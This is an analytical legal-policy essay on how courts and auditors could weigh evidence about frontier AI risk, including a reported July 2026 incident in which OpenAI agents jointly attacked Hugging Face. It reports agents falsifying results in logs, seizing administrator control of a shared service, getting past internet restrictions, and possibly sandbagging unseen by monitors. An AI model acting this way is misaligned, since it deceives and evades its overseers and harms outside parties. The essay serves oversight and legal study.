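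A chain of thought can leave out things that influenced the model's actions, so finding an admission of deceptive intent is stronger evidence than finding none. Suppose a deceptive model writes down its intention in 60% of its runs, and a reader wrongly sees such an intention in 1% of an honest model's runs. Finding such a passage in a run then has a likelihood ratio of 60 for the claim that the model is deceptive, and finding none has a ratio of 0.4. If the deceptive model writes down its intention in only 10% of its runs, finding a passage still has a ratio of 10, but finding none has a ratio of 0.91, which is almost no evidence.

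Wijk and colleagues found that the agents rarely wrote about hiding from humans. How reassuring that is depends on how often the agents would have written down such thoughts if they had them. OpenAI monitors its models' reasoning but doubts that it would catch GPT-6 Astra covertly sandbagging, which suggests caution. If Astra's chain of thought does not mention sandbagging, that is weak evidence that the model is trying its best.

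People also read only a small part of the July transcripts, many of which were millions of words or word fragments long. The researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, for most of the reading. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They saw no sign that it had lied to them, but they could not rule that out.

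### Who wrote the records, and could anyone have changed them?

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained false results that agents had inserted. All the cases the researchers found were small, obvious experiments, but more skilful falsification would be harder to spot. OpenAI, however, states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true if OpenAI means that agents never altered the stored logs, even though those logs contained false results. Anyone using the logs to judge risk would need to ask OpenAI whether it means this.

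The records had other weaknesses. Technical resets had erased parts of some transcripts, and individual actions had no time stamps, so the researchers had to estimate when each one happened. Agents also had administrator access to the system that stored their messages by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the messages, but the researchers thought it unlikely that agents had changed them in any important way. The two reports also disagree on some facts. Wijk and colleagues write that one agent found two working Hugging Face credentials, while OpenAI counts 14.

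Earlier messages might show how the behaviour began. OpenAI told the researchers that it had erased the message board when it rebuilt the system on 6 July. But according to its technical report, OpenAI preserved the old system's storage the day before, so a copy may survive.

In American courts, a party must preserve relevant records once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. This duty does not usually require a company to create logs it never kept, and routine deletion before a lawsuit is expected may be lawful. The five-year retention rule in California's SB 53 does not cover raw transcripts. A judge who might later need to reconstruct a training run should order the developer early to keep its checkpoints, reward records and transcripts.

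The authors' incentives matter too. OpenAI has lawsuits to defend. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI let them quote only 30 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the US agency that investigates plane crashes.

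OpenAI's admissions of its own failures are more credible than its reassurances. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to agents communicating through a shared service. The on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken administrator control of the service, but cyber evaluations resumed two days later. OpenAI did not detect the activity that led it to discover the Hugging Face attack until 19 July, six days after the attack ended. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a failure to act on several warnings. The incident gives reviewers an example of staff letting a run continue after a warning, which is relevant to any safety case that relies on staff to stop dangerous runs.

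OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, but the company improved its monitoring after learning what to look for. A fairer test would use an incident that the monitor's designers had never seen.

### From one incident to a forecast

One break-in proves that agents can work together to attack an outside company without anyone telling them to. Estimating how often this will happen requires a count of comparable runs, including those in which no attack happened. Wijk and colleagues could say only that OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents. The 700 attackers would be 3.5% of 20,000 agents, but only 0.8% of 90,000.

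Neither percentage is the probability that the next agent will attack someone. The 700 agents were not independent, because they shared discoveries and recruited each other, so for a forecast the July attack is closer to one event than to 700.

A judge could count experiments instead of agents. If this was the only such event in 100 comparable experiments, the estimated rate is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.03% to 5.4%. But the judge would have to decide what counts as an event and which experiments are comparable to one with this unusual mix of impossible tasks, persistent models and missing safeguards. In May, agents in an unrelated training run had used other people's exposed credentials to write to Hugging Face. Counting that as a second event would double the estimate.

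The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has recorded dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies and wants developers to log them systematically. Such logs would be much more useful for forecasting if they also included the number of similar runs without incidents.

An incident also becomes less relevant as models and safeguards change. OpenAI has shut down the research model, removed the shared service from its test environments and expanded its monitoring, so the July attack could not happen again in the same way. Yet in September another OpenAI agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions. The July attack is therefore weak evidence of how often today's agents will attack Hugging Face, but stronger evidence that agents can find gaps their developer has missed.

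Cotra went further in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calling the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one. The July records support calling it a major warning shot. The claim that it may be the last is a prediction about later models, which a court would have to judge as expert opinion.

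## How much weight does expert testimony deserve?

A judge would normally hear Cotra's prediction that the Hugging Face attack may be the last warning shot from an expert witness. American courts require expert witnesses to show how they reached their opinions, but the rules of evidence give much less guidance on how far to believe them. Scientific panels and forecasting researchers have developed methods for weighing conflicting estimates, but none of these methods has a record of predicting catastrophes like the ones at issue.

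### What a witness has to show

Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, a witness may give an expert opinion if she has the relevant knowledge, skill, experience, training or education. The side that calls her must show it is more likely than not that her knowledge will help to decide the case, that she has enough facts or data, that her methods are reliable, and that she has applied them reliably. OpenAI's *Defendants' Reply in Support of Motion to Exclude Opinions 3 Through 6* (2026) notes that in 2025 the Ninth Circuit rejected any presumption in favour of admitting expert testimony.

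Judges often assess reliability using the factors from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a Supreme Court case about whether a drug for morning sickness caused birth defects. A judge considers whether anyone can test the theory, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often the method gives wrong answers, and whether the field accepts it. The factors are flexible, and an expert does not have to satisfy all of them.

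Suppose an expert testifies that a developer's next model has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in its first year. Her estimate is very hard to test. A year without a catastrophe would barely count against it, since she gave that outcome a 98% chance. It would favour a colleague who put the risk at 0.1% by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.02. However, researchers can test some of the claims behind her estimate, such as whether the model can break out of a sandbox.

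An expert who estimates the risk of an AI catastrophe cannot give an error rate, because there has been no such catastrophe to check estimates against. Many AI researchers take the danger seriously, but they do not agree on a number or a way to calculate one. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median estimate was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. Other respondents were asked only about cases where humans failed to control the AI. Their median was 10%, although a narrower outcome cannot be more likely than the broader one that includes it.

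A judge could therefore exclude the 2% figure and still let the expert explain how the model might escape and what it could do next. Most lawsuits over frontier models are in state courts, where Rule 702 does not apply. But Florida has a very similar rule, and California judges must also exclude speculative expert opinions.

### The ruling on Stuart Russell

A federal judge in California considered testimony of this kind in *Musk v. OpenAI*. Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015. He sued in 2024, claiming that the company had betrayed its charitable purpose by pursuing profit. His expert on AI safety was Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who also testified in the Stop AI trial. Russell offered the opinions that AI is transformative, that it carries substantial risks unless people learn to control it, that companies have strong incentives to pursue artificial general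 intelligence (AGI) despite those risks, and that the risks could become catastrophic.

In a motion to exclude Stuart Russell's testimony, OpenAI called him a "prominent AI doomer" and his views "speculative", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court after its CEO co-signed*. The article notes that Russell and OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, had both signed a 2023 statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Altman's signature makes it harder for OpenAI to dismiss the concern as fringe, but it does not show that anyone can calculate the risk.

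At a hearing on 13 March 2026, OpenAI's lawyer said Russell had no scientific basis for putting the risk at 1–3% a year for ten years, according to Local News Matters. That would amount to a risk of about 10–26% over the ten years. Musk's lawyers replied that they had cited industry leaders' estimates only to show that a risk existed.

When a lawyer asked Russell in a December 2025 deposition whether there was a scientifically reliable way to put a percentage on extinction risk, he said it was "very difficult", partly because nobody understands how the systems work. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI says when it* quotes him saying that he did not know where one widely cited 25% estimate came from. He also argued that humanity would accept a risk closer to 1 in 100 million a year, and that the experts' statements gave no reason to think the real risk was anywhere near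 that low.

This last argument requires only good reasons to think that the risk exceeds the limit, not a precise estimate of the risk. That would suit a law requiring developers to prove that their models are safe. But Russell's expertise in computer science does not qualify him to decide how much risk society should accept, so a court would have to get the limit from another source.

On 25 March, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers found Russell qualified and allowed his first three opinions (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Pretrial Order No. 2*, 2026). OpenAI had objected that the opinions were irrelevant because Russell had not assessed its safety practices, but she thought they could still help the jury decide whether the company had broken its commitments.

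The judge excluded the fourth opinion, on catastrophe, because of the probabilities Russell cited. Musk's lawyers had confirmed that he did not adopt these figures as his own, and an expert may not simply pass on what other people have said outside court. She also relied on Rule 403, which lets a judge exclude evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value. She found that the danger did outweigh the value to that degree, to the extent that the opinion relied on unsupported probabilities.

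Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, took this to mean that Russell could still mention catastrophe without giving numbers, and prepared a slide doing so. OpenAI objected. On 30 April the judge barred Russell from discussing any catastrophic or extinction event, because the trial was about breach of charitable trust, not AI safety, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) reports that she added that a federal court might one day hear a case about the dangers of AI.

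The judge therefore based the April ruling on relevance. The March order concerned reliability, but only that of borrowed figures. She did not hold that nobody can forecast an AI catastrophe. NTD also quotes her as saying that Russell could testify to "the risks I've found credible", which might suggest that she doubted the risk of extinction. But NTD gets her name wrong and garbles another of her remarks, so a lawyer should check the transcript before relying on that phrase.

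In a lawsuit about catastrophe itself, the danger would be relevant. Rule 403 would also matter less, because it mainly protects jurors from being swayed by emotion, and judges usually decide on injunctions without a jury. An expert would still have to give and explain her own estimate, or leave numbers out.

In the same order, the judge admitted testimony from Paul Wazzan, Musk's damages expert, who had estimated that Musk's contributions accounted for 50–75% of the OpenAI nonprofit's value. Wazzan combined four factors, including Musk's donations and his stake in another AI company, without a formula. OpenAI called the method a "black box" that nobody could replicate. The judge allowed it because Wazzan had explained why each factor mattered and because experts in uncertain fields sometimes need new methods. She said that the complaint about cherry-picked factors affected the testimony's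 weight, not its admissibility. A forecaster who explains her reasoning in the same way could ask for the same treatment, although she would have less data than Wazzan, who could draw on donations and shareholdings.

### What the jury heard

Russell testified on 4 May about discrimination, job losses, misinformation and chatbot users who spiral into psychosis, according to ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial pitting Musk* (2026). He also told the jury that whichever company developed AGI first would have a very big advantage. eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* (2026) reports that he saw a "tension between the pursuit of AGI and safety", but that his role did not include assessing OpenAI's internal safety policies. Plaintiffs who want to stop a particular model would need a witness who had examined that model or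 its safeguards.

On 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. They answered only the verdict form's questions about time limits, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026). The verdict therefore does not show whether they believed Russell. It was advisory, and the judge adopted it on 20 May. Musk announced an appeal and asked her for a separate final judgment so that he could begin it, but she had not granted the request by mid-August, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026).

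### Panels that neither side hired

A judge who distrusts both sides' witnesses may prefer a report by a panel that neither side paid. In federal court, an expert may rely on such a report if others in her field reasonably would. But after the ruling on Russell, she should expect to explain why she agrees with the report's conclusions.

The International AI Safety Report is an obvious candidate for expert testimony that deserves weight. The British government commissioned it after hosting a summit on AI safety in 2023, and the second edition appeared in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, leads more than 100 contributing experts. More than 30 countries and several international organisations nominate an advisory panel to comment on drafts, but the writers control the text. Governments approve the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change line by line.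 The writers' control protects the AI report from that kind of political bargaining, but it also makes the choice of writers more important. A developer could point out that Bengio has himself warned that AI could cause human extinction.

Where experts disagree, the AI report usually describes the range of views. According to its first edition, some experts find loss of control implausible, some find it likely, and others see a modest risk that deserves attention because it would be so severe. The edition did not give the number of experts who held each view. IPCC reports use a fixed vocabulary in which "very likely" means a probability of at least 90%. Without a similar vocabulary, a judge cannot turn the AI report's description into a value of *p*.

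The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025. The Secretary-General nominates 40 people after an open call for candidates, and the Assembly appoints them for three years. The Assembly approved the first members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. Members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. These rules stop any one country or company from dominating the panel, but they do not test whether members make accurate forecasts. The founding resolution does not prescribe a scale of confidence or a procedure for minority opinions, so the panel has to settle both.

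Bengio is also a member of the UN panel, so if the two bodies reach the same conclusion, a judge should not count them as two fully independent sources.

How a panel reports dissent could change a decision. Suppose that 35 of 40 members put a risk at 0.1% and the other five put it at 8%. A summary of the majority view would put the risk below 0.2%, the threshold for halting a training run in an earlier example. The average of all 40 estimates is about 1.1%, more than five times the threshold. The EU's scientific panel can send an alert only with majority support, so those five members could not trigger one. Publishing every member's estimate, even anonymously, would keep the minority's view from being lost.

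### How good are the forecasters?

Some of the best evidence on forecasts about AI comes from a 2022 study by the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute, which brought together 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records on earlier questions about politics and economics. After months of debate, with rewards for good arguments, the two groups had hardly moved closer together. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%.

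Some of their shorter-term predictions can now be checked. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts gave 8.6%. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI did so in July 2025. In another of the institute's studies, the median expert expected no AI model to match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test until after 2030. A model had already done so when the institute published the study in 2025.

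Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. This is a reason to be wary of experts who say that a dangerous capability is many years away. It does not show that their estimates of extinction risk are too low, because those estimates also depend on whether anyone would misuse the capability and whether defences would hold. The institute found no clear relationship between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and how likely they thought extinction was.

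Waiting for more results would not help much in judging which expert is right about a rare event. If one forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% a year and another at 1%, ten years without a catastrophe favour the first by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1. Reaching a ratio of 20 would take about 330 such years. A judge can learn much sooner which forecaster is better at predicting what models will be able to do, and can give that forecaster more weight on the parts of the argument that depend on capability.

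### Combining estimates that disagree

Suppose three equally qualified experts put the risk from a model at 0.1%, 2% and 30%. The ordinary average of their estimates is 10.7%. A common alternative is the geometric mean of the odds, where the odds are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not. The three estimates become odds of about 0.001, 0.0204 and 0.429. The cube root of their product is 0.0206, which is a probability of 2.0%.

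If an order would avert only 2% of the expected loss, the threshold in the earlier halt example would be 5%. Given the same testimony, a judge who used the ordinary average would grant the order, but one who used the geometric mean would refuse it.

Whether to combine experts' estimates with the ordinary average or the geometric mean depends on why the experts disagree. They may hold incompatible theories, for instance about whether a model could ever escape human control. If the judge thinks each theory is equally likely to be right, the ordinary average is correct, because it is the probability that follows from her own uncertainty. But if the experts share a theory and differ because each has made errors in applying it, the geometric mean makes more sense, since one very high estimate is then probably a mistake and the geometric mean gives it less weight. The geometric mean has often done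 better than the ordinary average in forecasting tournaments, but those tournaments mostly covered much more common events.

Each method is also vulnerable to a different kind of exaggeration:

| Estimates | Ordinary average | Geometric mean of odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 2%, 30% | 10.7% | 2.0% | 2% |
| 1 in a billion, 2%, 30% | 10.7% | 0.02% | 2% |
| 0.1%, 2%, 90% | 30.7% | 5.4% | 2% |

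Suppose three experts estimate the risk at 0.1%, 2% and 30%. A developer's witness could reduce the geometric mean a hundredfold by replacing the 0.1% with 1 in a billion, which would barely affect the ordinary average. A plaintiff's witness could nearly triple the ordinary average by replacing the 30% with 90%. Neither change would affect the median, but the median would stay at 2% even if the highest estimate were well founded. A judge should therefore choose how to combine the estimates before seeing them, or at least check whether the decision depends on the method.

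### Weighting experts by their answers

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, developed a way to give more weight to experts who understand the limits of their own knowledge. Analysts have used it to assess nuclear accidents and volcanic eruptions. Each expert answers perhaps ten test questions whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each question, she gives a middle estimate and a range she is 90% sure contains the answer.

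If she judges her uncertainty well, about nine of her ten ranges should contain the answer, and about half of the answers should fall below her middle estimates. The organisers calculate how probable a record as bad as hers would be if her stated uncertainty were accurate. If only four ranges contained the answer, that probability would be about 1 in 7,000, and she would get almost no weight. They multiply the probability by a score that rewards narrow ranges, so that nobody can get a high weight by giving ranges too wide to be useful. The results, scaled to add up to one, are the experts' weights.

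In the example of the three experts, weights of 70%, 30% and zero, starting with the most optimistic, would give a combined risk of 0.67%, and the reverse order would give 21.6%. The combined risk therefore depends almost entirely on the test questions used to set the weights, and it is not clear what those questions should be for an AI catastrophe. Questions about progress on benchmarks would have favoured the AI experts over the superforecasters in 2022, while questions about how often predicted disasters happen might have favoured the superforecasters.

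Volcano experts can be tested on small eruptions, which are common and resemble large ones in some ways. For AI, the closest equivalents are questions about smaller incidents and upcoming test results, such as how many of 100 training runs will involve an attempt to get past internet restrictions. An expert's performance on these questions could help a judge weigh their testimony about containment, but it would be much less useful for weighing testimony about mass deaths. Scoring experts this way can also penalise people who know a subject well. Staff at AISI built the Zero Energy test, but they would have lost marks for predicting that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

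### Everyone has an interest

AI developers' employees know the most about frontier models, but many own shares in their employer, and OpenAI was worth $852 billion at the time of Musk's trial. Employees' admissions of danger are usually more credible than their reassurances, as with OpenAI's incident report. But warnings can also help a company by making its product sound powerful. The Decoder argues that OpenAI used threat scenarios to build its brand before its lawyers called Russell's views alarmist.

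Musk's side paid Russell $5,000 an hour. American lawyers may not make an expert's fee depend on the verdict, but they can choose whom to call. A plaintiff could find an expert to testify that a model was dangerous whether five or 60 of 100 qualified experts thought so. One expert's testimony is therefore almost no evidence of what the field thinks, and this applies equally to a developer's reassuring witness. A judge learns more from the expert's reasons and how well they survive cross-examination.

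Campaigners may have no money at stake, but they have made public commitments that can make them reluctant to change their minds. Russell signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in advanced AI development and co-founded the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Gonzalez Rogers counted the association as part of the experience that qualified him. However, an expert may have made such a commitment because the evidence convinced him. As in the Lake Superior case, it helps to know in advance what test result would change his mind.

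Litigants and researchers have interests too. The judge remarked that it was ironic for Musk to warn of these risks while building a company in the same field. The Forecasting Research Institute has received much of its money from a foundation that also funds work on AI safety, and evaluators such as METR need permission from developers to see the developers' models. A judge should know about these interests, though they don't show that the findings are wrong.

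Federal judges can appoint their own expert, as the trial court did in the Lake Superior case. But it would be hard to find an expert on frontier AI who has never worked for a developer, depended on one for access, or campaigned for limits on the technology. A judge might do better to appoint two experts who lean in opposite directions and ask them to write a joint list of the facts they disagree about.

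## What follows when evidence is withheld, or seen only by an auditor?

Expert witnesses can only argue about the records they have, and developers withhold much of what would help most. If developers usually publish good news, a judge has some reason to treat their silence as a sign of danger. American courts are more cautious and often require proof of fault before they assume that missing evidence was unfavorable. Alternatively, an auditor could examine the material and report on it, but this helps only if she sees enough and is free to publish what she finds.

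### When silence is bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained why sellers with good news tend to reveal it. Suppose five developers have measured the risk from their newest models, and the figures are 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%. Each can publish its figure or stay silent, but none can lie, because anyone can check a published figure. If all five stay silent, the public assumes each one's risk is the average, 3%. The developers at 1% and 2% look better if they publish, so they do. The three silent developers now average 4%, so the one at 3% publishes too. The last two average 4.5%, so the one at 4% publishes. Only the worst developer stays silent, and everyone can work out its figure.

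This argument requires results to be easy to publish and verify. Outsiders must also know that the developer has a result, and be suspicious enough to ask why they haven't seen it. Frontier AI meets these conditions only partly. Outsiders can rarely check a test score and may not know that a test took place.

More realistically, developers withhold some good results as well as bad ones. Suppose 300 of 1,000 test results are bad, and developers publish 20% of the bad results and 90% of the good ones. They withhold 240 bad results and 70 good ones, so the probability that an unpublished result is bad is 240/310, or 77%. If developers have other reasons for secrecy and publish only 50% of the good results, they withhold 350 good ones, and the probability falls to 240/590, or 41%. A bad result is 8 times as likely as a good one to go unpublished in the first case, and 1.6 times as likely in the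 second. If developers published 20% of good and bad results alike, this likelihood ratio would be 1, and silence would not be evidence either way.

A developer may be acting responsibly when it withholds evidence, and its silence may still suggest that the model is dangerous. Anthropic's worry that details about training could help its competitors applies to good and bad results alike, so it weakens the inference from silence to danger. But a developer has more reason to withhold a transcript if the model gave correct instructions for making a virus than if it got them wrong.

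Concern about spreading dangerous instructions can justify withholding a transcript, but it rarely justifies withholding the score. A developer can report that a model gave usable instructions in 3 of 50 attempts without publishing any of them. A judge should therefore be more suspicious of a missing score than of a missing transcript.

Reporting standards make missing information easier to interpret. STREAM, which Tegan McCaslin and colleagues published in 2025, is a checklist for reports on chemical and biological tests. It covers which threat a test relates to, how developers scored it, how they tried to draw out the model's abilities, how well humans did, and how the result affected the developers' conclusions. If most developers complete the checklist, a missing answer is easier to notice. In the earlier example, if a standard raised the share of good results published from 50% to 90%,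 each remaining gap would be much stronger evidence of a bad result.

But a developer can complete the checklist for every test it reports and still leave out other tests. Outsiders would need a list of planned tests, drawn up before anyone knew the results, to notice the omission. Leading medical journals have required such advance registration for clinical trials since 2005. Without a list, a plaintiff's lawyer could question the developer under oath about how many tests it ran and how many it published.

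### When a court may assume the worst

An adverse inference is a conclusion that a court draws against a party for withholding or destroying evidence. How much fault the court requires depends on what the party did.

Federal courts apply Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure when a party loses electronic records that it should have kept for a lawsuit, did not take reasonable steps to keep, and cannot replace. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can act to repair the harm, such as by letting both sides present evidence about the loss. The judge may presume that the records were unfavourable to the party that lost them only if that party meant to deprive the other side of them, and even gross carelessness is not enough. In *Epic Games v. Google*, for example, the judge found in 2023 that Google had intentionally let employees' chat messages disappear, and he told jurors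 they could infer that the messages would have hurt Google's case.

Under the federal rule, a plaintiff seeking an adverse inference from the loss of the agents' early messages in July would have to show that OpenAI should already have expected a lawsuit and that it erased the messages to keep them out of court. The plaintiff would probably fail on the evidence now public, because agents had taken control of the system that stored the messages, which gave staff an obvious innocent reason to rebuild it.

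A court can treat a disputed fact as proved against a party that disobeys an order to produce evidence about it. In *Insurance Corp. of Ireland v. Compagnie des Bauxites de Guinée* (1982), foreign insurers repeatedly failed to hand over records that could have shown whether they did enough business in Pennsylvania for a court there to hear the case. The trial judge took it as proved that they did, and the Supreme Court upheld his decision.

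California's Evidence Code has a milder rule that does not require misconduct. If a party offers weak evidence when it could have produced stronger evidence, whoever decides the facts should view the weak evidence with distrust. This could help the nonprofits that are suing five developers there. If a developer relied on its system card when it could have produced the transcripts, the judge could give the card less weight.

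None of these rules helps much at the start of a case. A judge who hears a request for an injunction before discovery has not yet ordered anyone to produce evidence, so no one has disobeyed her. Courts also generally refuse to hold a valid claim of legal privilege against the party that makes it.

An adverse inference also covers only what the missing record would have shown. If a developer destroyed the logs of a containment test, a judge might conclude that agents had escaped, but she would still need other evidence that an escape could lead to mass deaths.

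Courts require fault before drawing an adverse inference partly because the inference is a penalty, and they do not want to punish a company for losing files by accident. A regulator that is only estimating a risk can take a company's silence into account without blaming anyone, as the EU's AI Office can when it decides whether to test a model.

### How a court can use secret evidence

A judge can often avoid guessing what secret evidence contains by issuing a protective order, which lets a developer disclose trade secrets to a limited group. The order may allow the other side's outside lawyers and approved experts to see the documents, but not its executives. In software cases, experts often read source code on an offline computer in a supervised room, with limits on how much they may print.

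In 2024 lawyers for *The New York Times*, which was suing OpenAI over copyright, searched OpenAI's training data this way, on machines that OpenAI provided. They complained that OpenAI's engineers had erased some of their work, while OpenAI blamed a change that the plaintiffs had requested. A court reviewing safety records could avoid such a dispute by having a neutral party run the machines.

A judge can also read documents privately, which lawyers call *in camera* review. This works well for deciding whether a redaction covers a real trade secret. But when the question is whether a long transcript shows a model deceiving its developer, the judge may miss the important passage, and the plaintiff's lawyers cannot point it out. Courts are also reluctant to decide a case on evidence that one side has never seen.

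A court-appointed expert can supply technical knowledge that the judge lacks. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 706, the expert gives her findings to both sides, either side can question her, and in a civil case the judge decides how the parties share her fee. In a case about an AI model, she could read the transcripts at the developer's offices, file her conclusions publicly, and put the dangerous details in an appendix restricted to the lawyers and their approved experts.

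If a court kept the evidence secret, everyone outside the courtroom would have to accept a decision on a catastrophic risk without seeing the reasons for it. In *Center for Auto Safety v. Chrysler* (2016), the Ninth Circuit required "compelling reasons" to seal documents filed with a request for a preliminary injunction over an alleged fault in cars. Most lawsuits about frontier AI, however, are in state courts, which have their own rules on sealing.

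### What an auditor can vouch for

Auditors can examine confidential evidence without waiting for a lawsuit. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels.

| Level | Time and access | Example of what the auditor could conclude | What she could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, and some internal information | She found no evidence that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take more skill to draw out; undisclosed models; deliberate concealment |
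| 2: Moderate | Months; samples of training and test logs, internal documents, staff interviews | She repeated the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas she did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3: High | Years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | The company has no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself, or collusion among several parties |
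| 4: Very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, surprise inspections | The company is obeying agreed limits, even if it is trying to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

An auditor at level 1 mostly takes the company's word for what she cannot test. She can contradict a false claim about a capability, but she would not know if the company had run ten tests and shown her only the best three. Brundage and colleagues expect an auditor to detect such selection only at level 2 or above. A court worried about unpublished results therefore needs at least a level 2 audit.

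They estimate that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000–$600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more, while levels 3 and 4 could cost several million dollars a year. These sums are small compared with the $10 billion halt in the earlier example. Technical feasibility is a harder problem than cost. In January 2026, they thought developers and auditors could achieve only level 1 immediately, and expected level 2 to become possible by mid-year and levels 3 and 4 perhaps in 2027 with heavy investment. They recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

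An accurate audit of one model can also give a misleading picture of the company. Brundage and colleagues warn against judging a developer by its best-behaved product when it also has research models, customer-specific versions, and internal tools with more permissions. An auditor who had examined only ChatGPT the week before the Hugging Face attack could have given the product a good report and missed the unreleased research model behind most of the attacking agents.

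If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences, and they cite two standards for financial auditors. But those standards are milder. An accountant who cannot get enough evidence gives a qualified opinion or declines to give one. By declining, she tells investors that she could not verify the accounts, without telling them to assume fraud.

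In a lawsuit where the plaintiff has the burden of proof, an auditor who declines to give an opinion leaves the plaintiff with nothing to use, so the developer may gain by refusing the auditor access.

### METR's review of a risk report

An auditor can agree with a company's conclusion and still reject its argument. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development was very low. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report in May, several months before it reviewed Anthropic's mid-July models.

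METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) used non-public material from Anthropic. It also used evidence from METR's earlier review of Anthropic's report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developer. According to the updated review, that evidence included five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version of the sabotage report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In the sabotage review, METR (2026) considered how much the redactions covered, how material they were, whether Anthropic's reasons for them were sound, and whether those reasons were fairly balanced against the public's interest. A judge could apply the same four tests to a developer's redactions.

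METR agreed that the risk was very low but did not think Anthropic had adequately supported this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about how people used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, its framing and its lack of detailed questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". A reader with only Anthropic's summary would have had little chance of noticing that mistake. METR's other main objection was that AI could greatly speed up AI research, and so add to the danger, well before it fully automated the work.

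If METR had been limited to the evidence in Anthropic's original report, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It was persuaded by newer evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated research in any key field.

The lack of reports is some evidence that nobody achieved such a result, because many people were using the model and some of them would have wanted the credit. But a company that had automated its research might keep quiet to stay ahead of its competitors. For an unreleased model, which has no public users, a lack of reports would not be evidence at all.

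METR published both its original review and an update that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make. In its first review of this kind, METR (2025) had reported that both Anthropic's document and its own were revised several times during the process. Corrections make the final report more accurate, but they can hide how weak the first draft was. Seeing the uncorrected version would help readers decide how far to trust the company's next unaudited report.

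An auditor can also tell readers whether the redactions matter. In its risk report on four companies, METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers still have to trust METR, but they no longer have to guess whether the missing material was important. METR could not give the same reassurance about its heavily redacted October assessment of Anthropic.

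### Audit laws and promises

In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits will be annual, and the requirement starts on 1 January 2028 for companies that already qualify. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) gives the auditor access to all the material reasonably needed for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read the material on its premises and may restrict note-taking.

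The auditor then reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the act and assesses its internal controls. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and describe the redactions and the reasons for them as far as secrecy allows. State officials also receive the redacted copy. DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to an unredacted one. However, the act exempts any unredacted audit report that officials hold from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain one sometimes.

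The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward. This may be the act's most useful feature for courts, because a judge could order the developer to produce a report it was legally required to keep.

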